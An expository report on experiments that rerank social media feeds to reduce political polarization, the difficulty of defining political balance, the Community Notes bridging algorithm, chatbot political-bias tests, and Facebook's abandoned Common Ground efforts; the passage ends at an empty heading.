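Every ranker's estimated effect is a reduction in polarization, which is some reassurance that the overall result isn't a fluke of one design. The differences between rankers are much less certain. For instance, the gap between the two Jigsaw rankers is only about one standard error, and Stray, quoted in Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, says the experiment did not have the statistical power to tell the rankers apart.

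The overall result is fragile in other ways. The 1.5-point change on the thermometer is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the change in the combined measure is. The researchers also registered ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in positive experiences, at about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the polarization result, at roughly 0.02, would not. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the polarization effect shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. This is weak evidence that X produced much of the effect, because leaving out only the heavier X users made no difference.

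"Six months" also overstates how long people had used the new feeds when they answered the last survey. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September, about four months before that survey. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook only on 21 October, less than three months before the survey. Stray and colleagues argue that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change and that the study therefore measured the settled effect. That seems fair for the Jigsaw rankers but borderline for Add News on Facebook.

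About 17,000 people installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week, and 3,739 completed the last survey. Dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups, so it probably didn't bias the comparison. But those who stayed were unusually patient, and 62 percent of the sample leaned Democratic.

### What it costs in time and enjoyment

A company that sells advertising wants to know whether changing the feed will drive users away. In the preprint of the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time spent, but some of the differences were sizeable. People with the cleaner feed liked 4.15 percent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which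 covered the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes, so it is too strong to say that the change had no effect on engagement.

Stray and colleagues had far more data on time spent, and their results differ by platform. Four of the five rankers reduced time on Facebook by 5 to 8 percent of the average, though the smallest reduction fell just short of statistical significance. The same four increased time on X, and the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker increased it by about a sixth. The fifth, Diverse Approval, cut time on X by about a sixth and left time on Facebook and Reddit unchanged.

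Stray and colleagues' headline result is that the five rankers together reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These figures are almost identical to those the paper gives for the two Jigsaw rankers alone, so they probably describe only those two. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives a loss of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of only 0.13 on X. There is still evidence that particular rankers can make a feed less polarizing and hold people's attention on X, but the evidence is weaker for rebalancing in general.

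Nobody has explained why time spent on X rose. If a platform had already tuned its ranking to maximize time spent, any change should reduce it, as happened on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still gain socially without losing commercially. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief. That would fit Epstein and colleagues' finding that angry replies drive X's recommendations, but the experiment did not test Stafford's explanation.

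Time spent on a platform is also a poor guide to whether people like what they see. Participants reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. An index combining their answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The decline was about 0.05 among Democrats and 0.015 among everyone else. With Challenging Stereotypes, people liked, shared and commented on X about 40 percent more than usual but rated their experiences lower, so a company tracking only engagement would have judged that ranker a success.

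Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often gloomy, that being contradicted is unpleasant, and that both rankers added posts from accounts the user did not follow. The last of these can't be the full explanation, because Diverse Approval also added such posts and its users' experiences barely changed.

Jason Burton and colleagues compared several ranking methods and, as the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes, found that engagement ranking produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Participants nonetheless rated its feeds as more insightful. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues found a less favorable response to engagement ranking. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three rankings for eight weeks around the 2024 election.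 One mimicked the engagement-driven feeds of the large platforms, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most prolific and toxic posters. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left and chose a network with relatively little algorithmic pressure, so they may be the people most likely to welcome a calmer feed.

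### Opposing views, less hostility, or more news

Adding opposing views, demoting hostile posts and inserting news are all called improvements to a feed, but they change different things. Adding opposing views changes whose posts a person sees, and can easily add hostility too, since the posts available from the other side may be its angriest. Demoting hostile posts from either side changes the tone of the feed, but not necessarily the proportion of left to right. Inserting news shows users reporting they would otherwise have missed, and leaves less room for everything else, including hostile posts.

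The evidence is weakest for adding opposing views. Bail found signs of backlash, Levy found slightly warmer feelings toward the other side, and Nyhan found no effect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the algorithms Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes came closest to showing people common ground or opponents who defy stereotypes, and neither had a significant effect on polarization.

The same material may affect people differently. Ludwig and colleagues built news recommenders and tested them on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, using thousands of real articles about migration. One version favoured articles that suited the reader's politics, another offered a balanced selection, and a control group got articles at random. The version that suited readers' politics made moderates in both countries more extreme on the issues, which is about the most direct evidence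 there is for the filter-bubble worry. In Germany, compared with the random selection, the balanced version reduced affective polarization among moderates but increased it among people who were already politically extreme. A platform that gave everyone the same balanced feed might therefore make moderates less hostile to their opponents and extreme users more so. The American data did not show this pattern for affective polarization, so it may be specific to Germany or to a single topic.

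The case for demoting hostility is better. On X, Piccardi and colleagues both raised and lowered users' warmth toward the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, promoting constructive posts had no significant effect by itself, but doing so while also demoting outrage did. On Bluesky, the engagement-driven feed showed about 37 percent more posts expressing moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to see the people around them as more hostile to the other party. Brady and colleagues' toned-down feed reduced exposure to toxic posts and gave users a more accurate idea of what other people found acceptable. But improving users' beliefs about others is not the same as changing how they feel about the other party. Nyhan's treatment counts somewhat against this case, since it also reduced uncivil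 language and did not change attitudes, but the reduction was small and incidental.

Of the five rankers, Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, at 0.044 standard deviations. Levy found a similar effect, 0.03, by getting people to subscribe to opposing outlets. Add News drew a quarter of its stories from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones, and half from the middle. Its designers did not preserve that mix when matching stories to each user's interests, so an individual might have received a lopsided set. They also meant the ranker to teach people, but users learned nothing measurable and did no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Better knowledge of current affairs doesn't seem to explain the drop in hostility. The news may instead have reduced it by pushing other posts out of sight.

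On this evidence, a company that wanted to reduce hostility between parties would do better to demote hostile posts than to set a ratio of left-wing to right-wing posts. Inserting reliable news is a reasonable second choice if the company can accept some complaints. The effects are small, and it is uncertain whether demoting hostile posts works better than inserting news. Demoting hostile posts would also reorder Republicans' feeds slightly more than Democrats' feeds, even though the rule does not use party. In Piccardi's experiment, the classifier flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent of those in Democrats' feeds.

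### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered people while everyone around them kept their usual feeds. A platform that changed its ranking would do so for everyone at once, which could have several effects that none of these experiments could detect.

If a platform changed everyone's feed, the people who write the posts would respond. Politicians, journalists and full-time creators watch what gets seen, but they had no reason to change their style during these experiments, because a few thousand altered feeds make no difference to anyone's audience. If hostile posts stopped spreading, some authors would probably write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured, and they cite earlier work in which creators adapted to ranking changes. Adaptation could also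 weaken the effect, because authors who learned that a classifier favors personal stories and a respectful tone could express contempt in that form. The experiments did not test the classifiers against anyone trying to fool them.

Friends also influence each other. Someone whose feed has become calmer may share calmer posts with people outside the experiment. Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content. A normal experiment would not count this spread between friends, and if participants and controls were connected, it would make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a related loop between a ranking system and its users. In the model, giving likes and shares more weight increases engagement, misinformation and polarization. The result is theoretical,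 but an experiment that studies separate individuals for only days would miss this kind of reaction.

The browser extensions worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge kept their ordinary feeds for much of the day. That probably made the measured effects smaller. The extensions could also use only the posts the platform had already sent, usually a few dozen at a time, plus whatever the researchers had collected, whereas a platform could choose from everything its users had posted.

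It is still unclear whether small effects accumulate. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce partisan animosity that found an average improvement of 5.4 points on the thermometer, several times the effect they found themselves. But most of those attempts were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the gains last or can reach many people. People see their feeds every day, so a small effect might last as long as the new ranking does. It might also grow, or shrink as users learn to scroll past the new material. Most of the evidence comes from Americans in the months around an election, when there was more hostility to reduce than in an ordinary year.

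Researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once and follow them for a year or more to measure how creators and friends react. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that networks such as Bluesky make this more feasible, because outsiders can alter the ranking, the app or the moderation tools on a live service without asking permission. Brady and colleagues used that freedom but, like all the other studies, randomly assigned individuals rather than whole communities.

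## How would a company decide what counts as balance?

To rebalance a feed, a company has to decide which posts are political, how each one leans, what mix to aim for and over what period to measure it. Researchers have not agreed on the answers. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) found no commonly accepted definition of exposure diversity, even in the academic literature. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review arguing that researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist because they define and measure them differently.

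A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of each decision. A left-leaning user sees 100 political posts in a week, of which 60 lean left, 25 come from the centre and 15 lean right.

### Which posts are political?

A senator's post about a tax bill is clearly political, but a nurse's complaint about hospital staffing may or may not be. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2026) built a news recommender whose designers can adjust how much diversity it introduces. They used a classifier to pick out political articles, then had a language model label those as left, center, right or neutral. Any article the classifier rejects is therefore left out of the balancing.

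Suppose 20 of the left-leaning posts in the example user's feed are about a nurses' strike. If the company classifies the strike as local news rather than politics, the feed has 80 political posts instead of 100, and the left-leaning share falls from 60 to 50 percent even though the feed hasn't changed.

### Scoring the slant

A slant score is a number or label that places a source or post on a political scale. Companies and researchers can base it on an outlet's audience, ratings of the outlet, or the text of each post.

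An audience score averages the politics of the people who read or share an outlet. If 70 of every 100 people who share a newspaper's articles are on the left (−1) and 30 are on the right (+1), the newspaper scores −0.4. The score takes little effort to compute and covers any source with enough readers, but a fishing magazine popular with conservatives would score as right-wing. The score can also be circular, because a company may have inferred the readers' politics from the outlets they follow.

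Ratings of outlets avoid that circularity. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 40,000 articles from 41 American outlets. Each article gets its outlet's score, from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), from AllSides, which rates outlets using public opinion and expert assessment. A conservative column in a liberal newspaper therefore counts as liberal, and so does the newspaper's report of a flood. Outlet ratings also don't cover most people who post on social media.

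A language model can judge each post separately. Hardy and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.76 for their labelling method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the labels are right with how many true cases the method finds. An error rate near one in four would mislabel about 25 of the example user's posts, more than all the right-leaning posts combined. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of posts, but a systematic one, such as a tendency to read angry complaints about banks as left-wing, would tilt every feed the company corrected.

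All these methods can hide a person's mix of views. Someone who is liberal on health care and conservative on immigration might average out as a centrist, and the company would then treat centrist posts as like-minded. Earl and colleagues instead score users topic by topic and recommend articles that differ from what the user has read on the same topic. This describes most people's politics better, but the company has to keep a much more detailed political profile of each user.

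### Three targets for one feed

Once the company has labels, it needs a target. Suppose 25 percent of the country's adults are on the left, 40 percent in the centre and 35 percent on the right. The company could aim for equal thirds, match the population's mix, or cap like-minded posts at half of the total.

The cap changes this user's feed the least. The company replaces ten left-leaning posts and can choose the replacements, so all ten could come from the centre and the user would see no more right-leaning posts than before. Equal thirds requires 27 replacements, mostly with right-leaning posts. The population mix requires 35, because the left is the smallest group in this country.

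Suppose one large newspaper supplied 20 of the 60 left-leaning posts, and the people who rate outlets move it from left to centre. The user's feed is then counted as 40 left, 45 centre and 15 right, although the posts are the same.

| Target | Left / centre / right | Posts to replace, old label | Posts to replace, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33 / 33 / 33 | 27 | 18 |
| Population mix | 25 / 40 / 35 | 35 | 20 |
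| Cap on like-minded posts | left at most 50 | 10 | 0 |

The feed goes from breaking the cap to meeting it comfortably. Under equal thirds, the company would have added eight centrist posts but now has to remove 12. Anyone who can influence the ratings of a few large outlets can therefore change whether millions of feeds comply, which gives outlets a reason to lobby the raters.

### Different theories of democracy, different mixes

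Choosing between these targets partly means deciding what citizens are supposed to do. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes that choice under four theories of democracy. She concentrates on the liberal, participatory and deliberative theories and treats the critical theory only briefly.

Under the liberal theory, people know best what they need, and their main political task is to vote. A feed of cat videos is acceptable if the user chose it and hears about the main issues before an election. A filter bubble could be useful as an "expertise bubble" that helps a specialist learn more. Nobody has a right to an audience, but the recommender should not deliberately exclude an opinion. The dangers, under this theory, are that platforms or advertisers manipulate users' choices or that one company gains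 too much power over opinion.

Participatory theorists expect citizens to take an active part in politics. For them, a recommender should show the main viewpoints in society in fair proportion, and it might nudge a sports fan towards some political news. Deliberative theorists want people to weigh opposing arguments and come to an understanding, so they prefer equal representation and a calm tone. Personalisation helps here because the system can look for arguments a particular reader has never met. Critical theorists worry that proportional coverage and a calm tone both favour those who already dominate the debate. They would give extra prominence to marginalised groups and make room for angry or provocative material.

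Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned these theories into targets that a computer can check. The participatory target reflects the prevailing mix of opinions, the deliberative target gives every opinion an equal share, and the critical target inverts the prevailing mix. For the liberal theory, they measure how closely recommendations match the user's past reading. Applied to the original 60/25/15 feed, with past reading in the same proportions, the four theories give four verdicts:

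| Theory | Target mix | Posts to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 60 / 25 / 15 | 0 |
| Participatory | 25 / 40 / 35 | 35 |
| Deliberative | 33 / 33 / 33 | 27 |
| Critical | 43 / 27 / 31 | 17 |

The critical row weights each group by one divided by its share of the population. This is one way to invert a distribution, but it represents the theory poorly. Critical theorists are concerned with people whom public debate ignores, such as ethnic minorities, and the smallest of three large political blocs may not be ignored at all. Vrijenhoek and colleagues partly address this with a separate measure of how often recommended articles mention people from minority groups.

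A recommender can also score well on a theory's numerical targets without reflecting what the theory values. Hardy and colleagues set targets for each theory and scored several recommenders on how close they came. The highest score for the critical theory, 0.570, went to a method that finds articles similar to the average of what the user has already read. For the deliberative theory, their own system's best score was 0.561, while a method that sorted articles into 50 clusters and picked one at random from each scored 0.869, though few deliberative theorists would accept random selection as a model of public debate.

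Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. The critical approach is also hard to reconcile with balance. Helberger and colleagues say that a related approach, which they call adversarial, means giving up neutrality and balance as ideals because it aims to challenge whoever is dominant. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that researchers have wrongly neglected agonism, a family of theories that value political conflict instead of seeking to resolve it.

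A company can choose a theory of democracy without meaning to. Demoting hostile posts has the best support from experiments on attitudes, and it suits deliberative theorists' preference for a calm tone. But it would also push down some of the angry posts that critical theorists want people to see.

### Over what period, and counting what?

Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue that no single recommendation has to cover the full range of opinion, as long as the recommendations together do. The company still has to choose the period over which it measures balance. During a party's convention, most people's feeds will lean towards that party. If the other party's convention is two weeks later, the feed may be balanced over a month but not over either week. A daily target would force the system to look for unrelated posts from the other side to offset a news event.

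Measuring balance over long periods makes the rule easier to game. If an auditor checks only the three-month total, the company could run lopsided feeds for ten weeks and catch up in the last two. Measuring balance across all users combined is worse, because a platform with no overall tilt can still isolate every user from opposing views.

A company also has to decide which posts to count. The measure of opinion mix that Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose ignores order, as they acknowledge, so a feed could meet it with every right-leaning post at the bottom. Users also don't read everything they see. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The app's diversity looked different depending on whether Park measured what people said they wanted, what the app recommended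 or what they opened. People's clicks covered a narrower range of topics than their recommendations, but much of that gap arose because they opened far fewer articles than the app recommended. When Park compared equal numbers of clicked and recommended articles, the gap shrank, although the clicks were still more concentrated. The study measured topics, not political leanings, but the difference in numbers would also affect any comparison of the politics people see with the politics they read.

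### Trading relevance for balance

With a target and a period in place, the company can change the ranking. A simple method gives every possible feed a value and shows the user the best one:

value = total relevance of the posts − λ × number of posts to replace

Relevance is the score that the ordinary ranking gives each post. The last term counts how many posts the company would have to swap to reach its target, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each. When λ is 0, the ordinary feed is unchanged, and when λ is very high, the target becomes a quota.

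In between, λ is the amount of relevance that the company will give up to bring the feed one post closer to its chosen balance. In the earlier calculation with X's weights, praise for the user's own party scored 0.23 and praise for the other party scored −0.32. With λ at 0.3, the system would not replace the first post with the second, because that would give up 0.55. It would accept a post from the other side that scored 0.05, because that would give up only 0.18. The formula therefore favours the opposing posts that this user is most likely to tolerate.

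Counting posts is not the only way to measure the distance. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard formula from information theory:

distance = sum over all groups of: target share × log(target share ÷ actual share)

The distance is 0 when the feed matches the target. The example user's original feed is 0.17 from equal thirds and 0.27 from the population mix, using natural logarithms. The distance rises steeply as a group's share approaches zero, so this version penalises a feed with no right-leaning posts much more heavily than one with a few.

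Requiring diversity can burden some users more than others. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, imagine a network in which one group likes only one kind of content and a smaller group likes only another. They first require every user's mix to be close to the platform average. If the groups make up 60 and 40 percent of users and the permitted gap is 30 points, the most profitable feed shows the majority only content it likes, while half of what the minority sees is content it dislikes. They call this "tyranny of the majority".

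Their alternative is a floor that requires each user to see every kind of content at a rate at least γ (gamma) times the platform average. With γ at one half, members of the majority see 20 percent minority content, and members of the minority see 30 percent majority content. Both groups share the burden, though still unequally. Borgs and colleagues also analyse a softer version in which the platform may fall short of the floor but incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall, much like λ above.

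Hardy and colleagues cite evidence that reranking barely increases diversity when the posts the system has gathered are all alike, so they change the earlier step that gathers them. Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek (2020) add in *Diversity by design*, a paper for the Canadian government, that even a good recommender depends on the variety and quality of what people have published. If one side has published few thoughtful posts, a system held to a strict target will fill the gap with poor ones.

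### False balance, many parties and outsiders

A target mix counts posts by political side, whether or not their claims are true. If one side's supporters often repeat a false story about how officials counted votes, a company aiming for equal thirds would show more of these posts to people who had rarely seen them. Equal time makes sense when the question is how heavily to tax cigarettes, but not when it is whether smoking causes cancer.

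The company could check accuracy first and balance what remains. One of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Add News, did something similar by drawing only on reliable outlets. But people would then argue about which outlets count as reliable, and if more of one side's outlets fail the test, that side will call the test biased. Some exclusion is unavoidable in any case. Helberger quotes the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who thought it essential not that everyone should speak but "that everything worth saying shall be said", which requires somebody to judge what is worth saying.

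The target is harder to define in countries with many parties. An audit of YouTube's recommendations in France sorted politicians into the far left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and far right. If a platform gave each group an equal fifth, the two extremes would get 40 percent of the feed. Merging the extremes with their moderate neighbours would leave three groups with a third each, but the far right could fill the right's entire share. Equal shares for each party would let a party double its exposure by splitting in two. Shares based on votes avoid that problem, but they favour incumbents and give a new party almost nothing. The Kullback–Leibler formula doesn't help because, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge, it takes no account of some opinions being closer to each other than others. Showing a socialist too many social democrats can therefore count as much as showing them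 too many nationalists.

Some people don't fit on a left-right scale. A separatist, or a libertarian who wants both open borders and low taxes, might be labelled as centre or get no label. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose population-representative feeds, which would show each opinion in proportion to the share of the platform's users who hold it. An opinion that 3 percent of users hold would get about three posts in every hundred. They expect this to amplify opinions that many people hold but few express, which would help if a small number of prolific posters dominate the platform.

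The company would need to know what its users think. If it inferred this from their posts, the people who post the most would dominate the estimate too. It could survey users instead, but a platform's users may not resemble the country. A representative feed would also keep a new idea almost invisible until many people already believed it. The floor that Borgs and colleagues propose has a similar limit, because it doesn't apply to content that nobody on the platform sees.

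### Bridging: scoring agreement without left and right

Bridging-based ranking avoids most of these decisions because it rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so the company doesn't have to label anything as left or right. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X's system scores only the notes, but a platform could apply the same method to posts in the feed. Meta has adopted the principle too. According to its *Community Notes* page, a note will appear only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

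Each rating on X counts as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). The model tries to predict every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls μ the general mood, the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful. The leniency term corrects for raters who approve of nearly every note. The viewpoint numbers can be positive or negative. The model predicts a higher rating when the rater's and the note's numbers have the same sign, because their product is then positive, and a lower rating when the signs differ.

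No one defines the viewpoints in advance. The system starts with small random values and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, so people who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values. It also penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily for helpfulness and leniency than for viewpoints. When shared politics can explain a note's popularity, that popularity is therefore attributed to politics, and only the remaining approval counts as helpfulness.

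Two hypothetical notes each have 18 "helpful" ratings out of 20. All 18 raters from one camp approve the partisan note, and both raters from the other camp reject it. Nine of the ten raters in each camp approve the second note. In this example, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the camps sit at −0.7 and +0.7 on the viewpoint scale.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 90% | 90% |
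| Effect of viewpoint on ratings | +0.5 or −0.5 | none |
| Approval left over per rating | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The last row is lower than the one above it because of the penalty. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. The helpfulness score is the approval left over, multiplied by the number of ratings and divided by the number of ratings plus 8.97. X publishes a note if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint number is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. The bridging note passes. The partisan note fails because its score is too low and its viewpoint number is about 0.7 in size. With only ten ratings of the same quality, the bridging note would score 0.32 and fail too.

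This has an odd result near the threshold, where an extra "helpful" rating can make a note lose its place. With 18 ratings, the bridging note would score just over 0.40. If one more person rated it "helpful", but was so lenient that only 0.3 of the approval was left over, the score would drop to 0.397, below the threshold.

### What bridging favours and overlooks

Bridging favours material that both camps can accept, which makes it harder for one side to dominate by numbers. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that a high score in Community Notes requires agreement between raters with very different viewpoints, although the model gives careful and careless raters equal weight.

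It is also strict and slow. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta publishes 6 percent, and has concluded that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness score. About a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality, but many notes stop receiving ratings within a day. He suggests publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this added 35,945 notes out of 857,256, though it missed about a quarter of those that X had published.

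The single viewpoint scale is another limit. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the system uses only one scale to avoid overfitting, or mistaking noise in the ratings for a real pattern. If raters divide mainly over left and right, a note can win support from both sides while religious and secular people disagree about it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the ratings with two scales instead, but each additional scale needs more ratings to estimate, and more kinds of people would have to agree before anything passed.

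Bridging can also be manipulated. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress notes they disliked, and research showing that accounts can fake agreement between opposing groups.

The deeper limit of bridging is that agreement between camps ensures neither truth nor diversity. A well-founded complaint from a small minority may annoy both camps and score badly, so critical theorists would dislike bridging more than anyone. Both camps can also be wrong about the same thing. A feed built from widely approved posts could come entirely from moderate liberals, or contain no politics, and the user might never see the argument that divides the country. A company that adopts bridging no longer needs a slant score, but it has decided that common ground matters more than exposure to disagreement.

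### Balance in a single chatbot answer

A feed can balance views across 100 posts, but a chatbot often gives one answer to a political question. AI companies have begun to publish tests of how evenly their models handle such questions, and these tests involve the same choices about topics, sides and targets.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. This method requires OpenAI to define in advance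 what an unbiased answer looks like.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) instead compares a chatbot's responses to paired requests. The company's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and a matching request for the Republican one. A grading model then judged whether the chatbot had put equal effort and quality into both responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

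Pairing removes the need to define a neutral answer, but it sets a target of equal shares for two American sides. A model would lose marks for writing a weaker essay for the side with weaker evidence, and the comparison leaves out any third position. Two equally poor essays could pass. The test also measures balance across a pair of answers, while a user usually asks for only one. Anthropic therefore separately measured how often an answer acknowledged opposing arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs but acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 percent of its answers.

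## Why have companies started and abandoned rebalancing?

Facebook's staff designed several ways to rebalance its feed in 2017 and 2018, but its executives weakened or dropped most of them. Twitter's chief executive spoke of showing users alternative viewpoints at about the same time. Meta later reduced political content for everyone and then brought it back. The companies have publicly explained most of these decisions, but their explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because a company will give a respectable reason whatever its real one is. Documents that staff wrote before a decision are better evidence, but they mainly show what those staff believed. People who lost an argument are also more likely than the winners to give documents to a reporter.

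### What Common Ground proposed

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reconstructs the Facebook episode for the Wall Street Journal from internal documents and interviews. A 2016 Facebook presentation, credited to the sociologist Monica Lee, described extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. According to the presentation, Facebook's own recommendation tools led to 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. The figure concerns suggested groups, not the feed, but it gave staff a quantitative reason to think that the company's systems were adding to division.

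Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, championed the work that followed. A task force called Common Ground worked on polarization directly. Separate Integrity Teams, which were fighting fake news, spam and clickbait, came to work on polarization after finding that a small group of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of these problems.

Common Ground's members wanted people to stop vilifying their opponents. They wrote in 2018 that they were "explicitly not going to build products that attempt to change people's beliefs". Their aim was closer to that of later researchers who demoted hostile posts than to that of anyone setting a ratio of left to right. Under one proposal, if two members of a parenting group fought about vaccinations, the moderators could open a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often people posted on the topic. Another proposal would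 have suggested a wider range of groups than people ordinarily came across. The team's data scientists had noticed that some groups, often built around a hobby, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively.

The most ambitious ranking change came from the news feed's Integrity Team, led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system. Facebook's engagement measures gave someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items far more influence than someone who engaged with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some appeared on the platform for as much as 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Uribe's proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of content that these accounts disproportionately favoured. It would have most affected content popular on the far right and far left,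 and given people in the middle more influence. Like bridging-based ranking, it needed no slant scores.

### How the proposals lost

Every significant change of this kind needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Employees nicknamed the review "Eat Your Veggies". When the departments disagreed, the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

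Joel Kaplan, the head of policy and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, played a central part in the review. People familiar with his comments told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some changes, and that in handling the others he had tried to bring discipline and rigour to the process. Negative reviews from his team ended work on a system for classifying hyperpolarized content. The wider review also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

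Unequal effects were a recurring difficulty. The Integrity Teams had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule that ignored politics could reduce conservatives' reach more. Suppose a rule halves the reach of every clickbait post, and 10 percent of right-leaning posts are clickbait compared with 4 percent of left-leaning ones. If all posts start with equal reach, the right loses 5 percent of its total reach and the left loses 2 percent. Conservatives could call the rule biased even though it treats every post alike.

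Facebook had reason to expect that accusation, because in 2016 it had faced allegations of suppressing trending stories from conservative outlets. The company's general counsel told Congress that an internal review had not substantiated them, but Facebook's reputation among conservatives suffered, and Kaplan became more involved in ranking decisions afterwards. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review, described a different worry, that overzealous engineers might let their own politics influence the platform.

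Executives objected that Sparing Sharing could penalize a hypothetical Girl Scout troop whose members became prolific sharers to sell cookies. Kaplan later said that he did not remember the example, but that he had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 percent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked staff not to bring him something like that again.

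In September 2018 managers told the news feed team that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". Cox, the remaining staff's senior advocate, left several months later after a disagreement about private messaging. Common Ground disbanded. The Integrity Teams survived, as did a few weakened projects, including one that promoted news stories popular with a broad range of users rather than only with partisans.

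The documents show what the teams proposed and that they expected drawbacks. In mid-2018 Common Ground described some of its own ideas as "antigrowth" and wrote that Facebook would have to "take a moral stance". The documents do not establish that Zuckerberg or Kaplan turned the ideas down for that reason. The accounts of Kaplan's remarks and Zuckerberg's 80 percent cut come from people who heard them firsthand or secondhand, some of whom may have been on the losing side of the dispute. Horwitz and Seetharaman also report no experiment showing that the proposals would have reduced polarization, so the executives were rejecting plausible but unproven ideas.

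### Facebook's reply

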